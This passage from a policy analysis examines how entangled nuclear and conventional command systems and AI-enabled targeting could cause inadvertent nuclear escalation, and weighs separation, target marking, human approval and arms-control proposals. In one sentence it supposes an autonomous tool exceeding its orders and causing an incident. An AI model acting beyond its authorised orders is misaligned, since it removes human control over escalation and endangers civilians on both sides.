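- Both sides lose ways to signal. An enemy can show restraint by leaving a dedicated nuclear satellite alone, but that is much harder if nuclear traffic runs over every network it wants to attack.

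They propose testing how the whole system would degrade under attack and telling leaders what to expect. They also want officials above the individual armed services to decide how many systems to dedicate to nuclear command, since those officials would send and receive the signals. This allows some separation, and the remaining disagreement with Acton is largely about how much.

### The argument that leaders would not escalate

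Matthew Kroenig and Mark Massa, who wrote the 2021 Atlantic Council brief, make a more basic objection. They say the theory depends on "use it or lose it", the idea that a state which fears losing its nuclear weapons will fire them first. They call this a false dilemma because the state could instead negotiate, surrender, retaliate with conventional weapons, or send its submarines to sea and disperse its mobile missiles. Firing first at a country that can retaliate would bring on the disaster the state was trying to avoid. A limited nuclear strike would not help much either, since its threat depends on having more weapons to fire, and those are what the state fears losing.

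This is a strong argument against expecting a deliberate nuclear attack as soon as a radar or satellite fails. It is weaker against Acton's account as a whole, because some of the alternatives that Kroenig and Massa list, such as dispersing missiles and putting bombers on alert, are the ambiguous steps that Acton expects to come first. They concede that higher alert levels and delegated launch authority might cause an accident. They also assume that the state knows it is not yet under nuclear attack, but in the satellite scenario leaders might think one has begun.

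Most of Kroenig and Massa's historical cases concern dual-use weapons. In 1999, for example, India bombed Pakistani forces in Kargil with Mirage aircraft that could also carry nuclear weapons, and the war stayed conventional. The closest case to an attack on command systems is the 1991 Gulf War, when American-led forces wrecked Iraq's command network and Saddam Hussein did not use chemical weapons. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons and faced opponents who did. Kroenig and Massa acknowledge that no one has ever blinded the command system of a nuclear-armed state.

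A more convincing objection to complete separation is that the United States would have to give up, rebuild or hold back most of its bombers, many fighters and its cruise missiles. Dual-use weapons may also be stabilising, because they increase the number of targets an enemy would have to destroy in a disarming strike.

### Where selective separation still helps

Three of these objections rule out full separation. Nuclear and conventional forces have to share missile warning, a rival cannot verify that the other systems are separate, and dividing dual-use weapons as well as command systems would be enormously expensive. The objection from Cold War practice is weaker, because it shows only that states could tolerate shared systems when conventional weapons threatened those systems less.

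The verification problem also matters less because the split protects the United States from misreading an attack even if Russia never verifies it. If Russia attacks American tactical satellites after the split, the officials in Washington who could misread the attack will know which of their own satellites carry nuclear orders, and they can see that ESS is still working.

Verification matters when Russia decides whether to attack ESS itself. If Russian commanders suspect that it carries conventional traffic, they may attack it to win the conventional war. The United States could make this less likely by giving its conventional forces enough other capacity to do without ESS. A public promise not to use ESS for conventional orders might help a little, though Russia would have reason to doubt it late in a losing war.

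Dedicated satellites also make the nuclear command system easier for an enemy to find and attack. Hays and Mineiro warn that China in particular may see weakening America's space-based nuclear command as an attractive way to gain an advantage. With two to four ESS satellites, an attacker would have few targets to destroy. The split therefore needs backups on the nuclear side, including aircraft and ground links, so that losing those satellites would not cut off the President.

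Separation could also expose the tactical satellites to attack. If fear of a nuclear response now restrains enemies from attacking AEHF, they may feel freer to attack its tactical successors. Separation would then lower the United States' risk of nuclear war but raise its risk of losing communications in a conventional one. That may be a good trade for a ministry worried about escalation, but the armed services have to plan for the losses.

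A reasonable rule would be to separate a system when an enemy has a strong conventional reason to attack it, when its loss could look like the start of a nuclear attack, and when nuclear and conventional users do not need to share the same equipment. Secure satellite communications meet all three conditions, while missile warning meets only the first two.

### Pressure to join the networks

Military planners are also moving towards closer integration. The Pentagon's Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control programme is meant to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the armed services. Hays and Mineiro put the Department of the Air Force's share at more than 55 programmes and $21.5 billion in procurement. They think nuclear command must be integrated into this wider network because modern command systems are already so closely connected. They also worry that the organisations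 now buying the equipment do not give nuclear requirements enough weight. Moving from analogue to digital equipment also opens more routes for a cyberattack.

The integration goes beyond networks. In *Air & Space Power Journal*, Wirtz and Larsen describe growing American interest in combining conventional and nuclear forces and in returning nuclear weapons to regional commands. Units that train for both conventional and nuclear war will want communications that work for both.

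AI adds to the pressure to combine nuclear and conventional systems, because it works better with more data. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review listed "advanced decision support technology" among the means of modernising nuclear command. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in October 2024 that AI would improve decision-making but must never make the decisions. His statement leaves open whether the software used to prepare a President's briefing may draw on the same data and models as the conventional campaign.

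If the networks are going to merge, separate data and software become more valuable. Nuclear staff could receive information from the conventional network through a one-way link, which would prevent an intruder in that network from reaching nuclear systems but would still let false information through. They could also keep their own copy of the raw sensor data and run their own models on it. These measures would keep duplicate hardware to a minimum.

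Within nuclear command, the Pentagon already distinguishes the everyday system from a "thin line" of links meant to keep the President connected through a nuclear war. The thin line is the natural candidate for strict separation. A ministry could let the everyday system share networks and AI tools, as long as the thin line worked without them.

Commercial satellites complicate this decision. Ukraine's use of them has shown how much they can do for an army, and the Space Force wants a "hybrid" system that combines government, allied and commercial satellites. Many small satellites are harder to destroy than a few large ones. General Chance Saltzman, then head of the Space Force, asked how many satellites an enemy would have to shoot down if nuclear command ran across 400 of them. Hays and Mineiro accept the benefits for most missions but doubt that a hybrid system is best for nuclear command.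 Shabbir (2026), in *Hybridizing nuclear command, control and communications systems puts space infrastructure at risk*, opposes the idea more directly. If a commercial network carries nuclear orders, an attack on the company's satellites for ordinary military reasons is also an attack on nuclear command.

Hays and Mineiro also describe a scenario that illustrates Snyder and Blanc's worry about unhardened systems. An enemy frustrated by commercial satellites in low orbit might detonate one nuclear weapon there. Radiation would disable most or all of the unhardened satellites within weeks or months, without directly killing anyone on the ground. The enemy might therefore see this as the least provocative way to use a nuclear weapon. Adding hundreds more unhardened satellites would not solve the problem.

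### Using AI to defend shared systems

For systems that have to stay shared, CNAS suggests using AI to make attacks less rewarding. Software could detect an intrusion sooner, reroute traffic around a jammed satellite, or warn operators that another spacecraft is approaching. This could help with missile warning in particular, where separate satellites would not solve the problem.

CNAS and RAND point to opposite effects of making a network better able to survive an attack. The enemy gains less by attacking it, but also runs less risk of provoking a nuclear response. Which effect matters more probably depends on what the defences protect. If they keep only the nuclear links running, an enemy can still cripple conventional operations and may feel safer doing so. Keeping the conventional service running as well leaves the enemy much less to gain. A ministry that wants to discourage attacks should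 therefore protect a shared system's conventional users as well as its nuclear ones.

Defences can also look threatening, because a satellite that can move to block an attacker could use the same ability to attack. Saltzman has acknowledged that a build-up of defensive weapons in space could at some point make others feel threatened. Cyber tools that detect attacks, repair damage and reroute traffic inside a state's own networks are less likely to alarm an adversary or reach its nuclear systems, so they are the better place to start.

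## Keeping AI-enabled operations away from other states' nuclear systems

A ministry that has protected its own satellites can still cause a nuclear crisis by attacking another state's. It therefore also has to decide which of a rival's systems its forces should leave alone in a conventional war, and make sure that its AI-enabled tools comply with that decision. Much of this can be done without a treaty. Acton and colleagues wrote in 2018 that US relations with China and Russia were so poor that only unilateral steps were realistic, and arms control has gone backwards since then.

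### One responsible official and a review of war plans

Acton would start by putting a senior official in charge, and suggests the Pentagon's under secretary for policy. This official would make commanders and civilian leaders aware of the risks of entanglement, and check that the armed forces consider them in all relevant activities. Leaders who know that an enemy might attack a shared satellite for conventional reasons are less likely to overreact when it happens. They may also choose a different target for their own attack if they know the enemy could misread it.

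This remedy is modest, but in 2018 Acton and colleagues saw little evidence that the United States had fully considered entanglement in its war planning or purchasing. They wrote that few people in China and Russia regarded inadvertent escalation as a serious risk. Leaders who don't take this risk seriously do less to prevent escalation in peacetime and are quicker to assume the worst in a war.

Reviewers of war plans would ask, for each planned attack on a command system, whether the target has a nuclear role, what destroying it would achieve, and whether another operation could achieve the same thing. The alternative may be expensive. In 2019, Acton gave the example of defending the Baltic states, where NATO had few troops and relied on sending reinforcements quickly. In a war, the United States would probably strike deep inside Russia, including at command systems, to give those reinforcements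 time to arrive. Stationing more troops there beforehand would reduce the need for such strikes, though Russia would find the troops provocative.

### Marking targets and requiring approval

The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 shows what a targeting rule would have to cover. India fired BrahMos cruise missiles, which had AI-based guidance and target recognition, according to the SIPRI report *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025). India aimed one strike at the Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead.

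Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, treats this as an attack on nuclear infrastructure by AI-enabled weapons (*AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, 2026). That may overstate the case, since the target was an air base near the command centres and neither account suggests that software chose it. But a rule that protected only the command centres would have allowed the strike.

Acton does not explain how targeting staff would put restraint into practice. As an illustration, a ministry could adopt four rules:

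- Each entry in the targeting database records whether a nuclear role is confirmed, suspected or unknown, and when an analyst last checked.
- The mark extends to the area around the site and to the networks connected to it.
- Some categories, such as long-range early-warning radars and satellites in very high orbits, count as nuclear-related unless analysts have good evidence that they are not.
- Software that nominates targets can read the marks but not change them. A marked target goes to a named official above the regional commander, with a short note on how the enemy might interpret the attack.

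In September 2026, two participants in a US-Chinese expert dialogue, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, made similar recommendations on cyber operations to both governments. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), Sisson argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command system. Jiang wanted an explicit ban on autonomous attacks against such systems, and a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two countries could not use the same words for different levels of autonomy. Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals when AsiaOne reported them.

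Su and colleagues point out that the United States promises to keep a human "in the loop" for nuclear decisions but requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment" for autonomous conventional weapons. A conventional strike on a Chinese or Russian nuclear command post would fall under the weaker rule. The Pentagon could apply the stronger rule to any attack on a marked target.

Human approval mainly guards against accidental escalation. It can also help prevent inadvertent escalation, but only if the approving official knows about the target's nuclear role and thinks through the enemy's response. Even then, AI may have produced the information the official relies on. Shanahan (2026) warned in *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations* that the most consequential risks may come from AI speeding up decisions and "shaping what commanders believe to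 be true", even if no machine ever controls a nuclear weapon.

### Why more targets mean more mistakes

Suppose 2% of the targets an AI system nominates have a nuclear role, and a filter based on the database catches 95% of those. The filter also wrongly flags 5% of ordinary targets, and an official needs 15 minutes to review each flag. These figures are invented.

| | 1,000 nominations | 10,000 nominations |
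|---|---|---|
| Targets with a nuclear role | 20 | 200 |
| Nuclear-related targets the filter catches | 19 | 190 |
| Nuclear-related targets it misses | 1 | 10 |
| Ordinary targets it flags by mistake | 49 | 490 |
| Time needed to review all flags | 17 hours | 170 hours |

The filter is equally accurate in both columns, missing one nuclear-related target per thousand nominations. But the enemy reacts to the number of attacks. If each target the filter missed had a 1% chance of leading to nuclear use, and the chances were independent, one miss would carry a 1% risk and ten would carry nearly 10%. The real risk could rise faster, because ten hits on warning and command systems look more like a deliberate campaign than one does.

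Speed makes this worse. If an AI system produces 10,000 nominations in a week, when human analysts would have produced 1,000, all ten mistakes may happen before anyone has investigated the first or explained it to the enemy. Reviewers would also have 90 seconds for each flag instead of 15 minutes, and many would probably start approving whatever the software proposed.

The example is also too optimistic, because it assumes that the database lists every target with a nuclear role. Suppose intelligence has identified only 160 of the 200. The filter catches 152 of those, so it misses 48 of the 200. Even a perfect filter would miss 40, since it can only flag what analysts have entered. If the ministry tested the filter against its own database, the result would still be 95%, because the testers would not know about the other 40 targets.

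Such gaps are likely. Su and colleagues describe nuclear command systems as opaque and very different between countries. A target's role can also change during a war, for instance if an enemy loses its usual links and moves nuclear traffic to a previously conventional network. Restricting whole categories of target helps because it does not require knowing what each radar does. A ministry could also limit how many command targets its forces may attack in a day, so that officials have time to review them properly.

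### Chinese and Russian incentives

China may not want to separate its nuclear and conventional missile forces, because the United States would then know which missiles it could bomb with less risk of nuclear escalation. If American planners cannot tell a conventional missile brigade from a nuclear one, or suspect that both use the same command post, they have to consider that risk before attacking either. Acton and colleagues expected China to resist disentangling for this reason, and because the Rocket Force, which runs the country's land-based nuclear missiles, would find it hard to organise. They thought the main obstacle for Russia would be the cost of separate systems.

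If the United States refused to attack anything with a nuclear role, China would have a good reason to put more of its conventional command into nuclear facilities. Requiring senior approval for such attacks is therefore better than banning them completely, since China could not count on a shared site being safe. The United States could also announce that it has a review process but keep its list of restricted targets secret. That would reassure China less than a public promise, but would be harder to exploit.

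If cost is the real obstacle to separating Russia's nuclear and conventional command systems, Russia has less to gain from deliberately mixing them. In principle, it might be interested in backups or a cheaper way to separate a few important links, but it would be very unlikely to accept American help in designing its nuclear command system.

### Threatening retaliation instead

The United States took a different approach in 2018, when it threatened a nuclear response to attacks on its nuclear C3I. The threat tries to protect American systems by deterring attackers and requires no restraint from US forces. Other states also link nuclear weapons to non-nuclear attacks. Su and colleagues cite a 2017 French review which acknowledged that cyber and space incidents could cross the nuclear threshold, and describe North Korean and Russian policies that allow nuclear use in response to some conventional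 attacks.

A threat can at least make an enemy aware that a satellite has a nuclear role. Acton thinks public statements could help do this, but he would prefer less aggressive language. For example, Washington could explain that it also uses these satellites to watch for a nuclear attack, and that losing them for any reason would make it fear one. This would give a Russian commander the same warning without committing a President to nuclear war over a satellite.

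It is unclear whether the 2018 threat still stands. In August 2026, Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, said that the United States would focus on "rationally employable, limited options" for managing escalation, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). Those options could include a limited nuclear response to an attack on early-warning satellites, but Colby's phrase does not refer to satellites. Colby holds the post that Acton would make responsible for preventing inadvertent escalation.

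### Agreements between rivals

Formal arms control has weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. In May, the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to agree on a final document for the third review conference in a row. The United States said it had proposed multilateral talks on strategic stability, but in a July speech, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Kimball called the offer vague. In September, Kimball wrote that the Trump administration had not engaged constructively with China or Russia since New START ended.

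Acton and colleagues propose several agreements for a time when relations improve. Four of them directly concern attacks on command systems. The assessments of how states could verify these agreements and who would resist them are mostly inferences.

| Proposal | What it would cover | How states could check it | Who might resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anti-satellite tests above a set altitude | Tests against the orbits that hold the most important warning and communications satellites | Radars and telescopes can track launches and debris. A test that hits nothing is harder to identify | Armed forces that want such weapons |
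| No cyber interference with C3I | Spying as well as sabotage, with or without AI | Very difficult. The victim may never find the code or learn who wrote it | Intelligence agencies, and planners who want to disable missiles before launch |
| Treaty limits on long-range gliders | The number of American and Russian gliders, but not their targets | Inspections and exchanges of data, if a new treaty included them | Forces that want conventional gliders without giving up nuclear missiles |
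| Joint US-Chinese statement on attacks against nuclear C3I | The risks of attacking these systems by any non-nuclear means | Only by watching how each side behaves | Commanders who worry that it would put useful targets off limits |

The altitude limit is the easiest to check, but it would not stop a state from using weapons it had already tested, or from jamming or hacking a satellite. Acton and colleagues also suggested banning the testing and deployment of weapons built specifically to attack satellites. Such a ban now looks harder to achieve, since the United States has acknowledged having weapons in orbit.

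A successor to New START would have been the natural treaty to cover gliders, but none exists. If conventional gliders and nuclear missiles counted toward the same limit, each glider would take a place that could have gone to a nuclear missile, giving the armed forces a clear reason to object. An agreement between Washington and Moscow would also leave out China.

The cyber norm would do the most to reduce the AI risks, but Acton admits that it would be very hard to define and enforce. American allies might also object. Su and colleagues think that countries such as Japan, if they lose confidence in US protection, may want cyber and electronic weapons that can disrupt an enemy's nuclear command. Sisson's narrower rule would still let a government order such an attack, so it might be easier to accept. However, the victim could not tell from the code whether a person had started the operation.

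A joint statement would be the simplest first step. It would not require either side to give up a weapon, and it might suit Beijing, which wants Washington to worry about attacking shared systems. Its value would depend on whether both militaries then changed their plans.

Perry World House is more hopeful about agreements on AI and nuclear weapons than about traditional arms control. It argues that armed forces adopt AI slowly, so an agreement reached now could cover systems that will keep changing for years. Companies have also published some of their standards and testing methods, which negotiators can refer to without revealing classified programmes. This argument is more persuasive for testing standards than for cyber operations, where states would still want to hide their tools and targets.

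### What promises about human control leave out

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also called for prudence in developing military AI, but set no specific limits. Britain, France and the United States had gone somewhat further in 2022 by promising to keep humans involved in actions critical to "informing" a nuclear decision as well as carrying it out. In December 2025, the UN General Assembly passed a resolution urging nuclear-armed states to adopt policies that keep AI-enabled nuclear command systems under human control. In May 2026, Russia told other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that human judgement plays a decisive role in its control of nuclear weapons.

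These promises all concern a state's control over its own nuclear weapons, so none would stop it from using AI to attack another state's satellites or radars. In the satellite scenario, Russian officers could use AI to plan the attack, and a President could personally order a nuclear response, without either government breaking its promise.

Specialists noticed this gap early. In 2024, the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* warned that existing initiatives did not adequately address the escalation risks from autonomous weapons and decision-support systems. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su and Chernavskikh, 2025) called for clear limits on AI in "nuclear and related systems". Shanahan called the Biden–Xi statement an important starting point and hoped that Trump and Xi, who were due to meet on 24 September 2026, would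 turn it into concrete measures. In November, Perry World House wrote that governments had still not formally committed to renouncing AI that could decide to launch nuclear weapons, which would be the easiest commitment to make.

### Newer proposals

Su and colleagues come closest to closing the gap by suggesting that states ensure drones never carry nuclear weapons or attack nuclear infrastructure. The ban on attacking nuclear infrastructure could have required Ukraine to spare Russia's dual-use bombers even while they were attacking it, although an agreement among nuclear-armed states would not bind Ukraine. A narrower rule protecting early-warning radars would be easier to defend, but Ukraine might still object if a radar helped Russia in the conventional war.

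They think states are unlikely to ban whole types of AI-enabled weapon, because each hopes to gain an advantage from them. They propose regulating behaviour instead, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in their agreements on incidents at sea in 1972 and dangerous military activities in 1989. They cite Australia, Britain and the United States testing AI on sonar data to track Chinese submarines. An agreement like the Cold War ones could set procedures for underwater drones near missile submarines. Its advantage is that the other side can sometimes see what a drone does but can't see the software inside it.

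Su and colleagues also propose hotlines for AI incidents, as does Jiang. A government could use one to tell the other side, before it retaliates, that an autonomous tool had exceeded its orders. But a hotline only works if someone at the other end is allowed to answer. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University notes that Chinese officials refused American calls during the "spy balloon" incident of February 2023, and that Chinese leaders may take days to settle on a response. An automated cyber exchange could end long before then. The two sides would therefore have to agree in advance to let duty officers pass on basic facts without waiting for their leaders.

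The Firebreaks project aims to produce more specific safeguards. The Arms Control Association, the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European Leadership Network run it with funding from the Carnegie Corporation of New York. According to the European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks*, specialists will draw up a menu of policies and assess them for the United States, using methods such as tabletop exercises. They will then ask experts on other nuclear-armed states whether the ideas would work there. The project description gives no results yet.

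Kimball's examples of firebreaks include keeping AI-assisted early warning physically disconnected from launch authority and barring AI from choosing targets for nuclear war plans. Both would help keep an error from leading to a nuclear launch. They would not prevent a conventional strike on another state's radar, though Kimball also wants measures for conventional systems entangled with nuclear forces.

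On 1 November 2026, the Arms Control Association's journal, Arms Control Today, published "Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration Into Nuclear Weapons Operations". A companion article, the association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), argues that states need cooperative agreements to turn the principle of human control into working safeguards. To reduce the risk of conventional attacks on nuclear systems, those safeguards would have to apply to the staff who choose conventional targets as well as the officers who control nuclear weapons.
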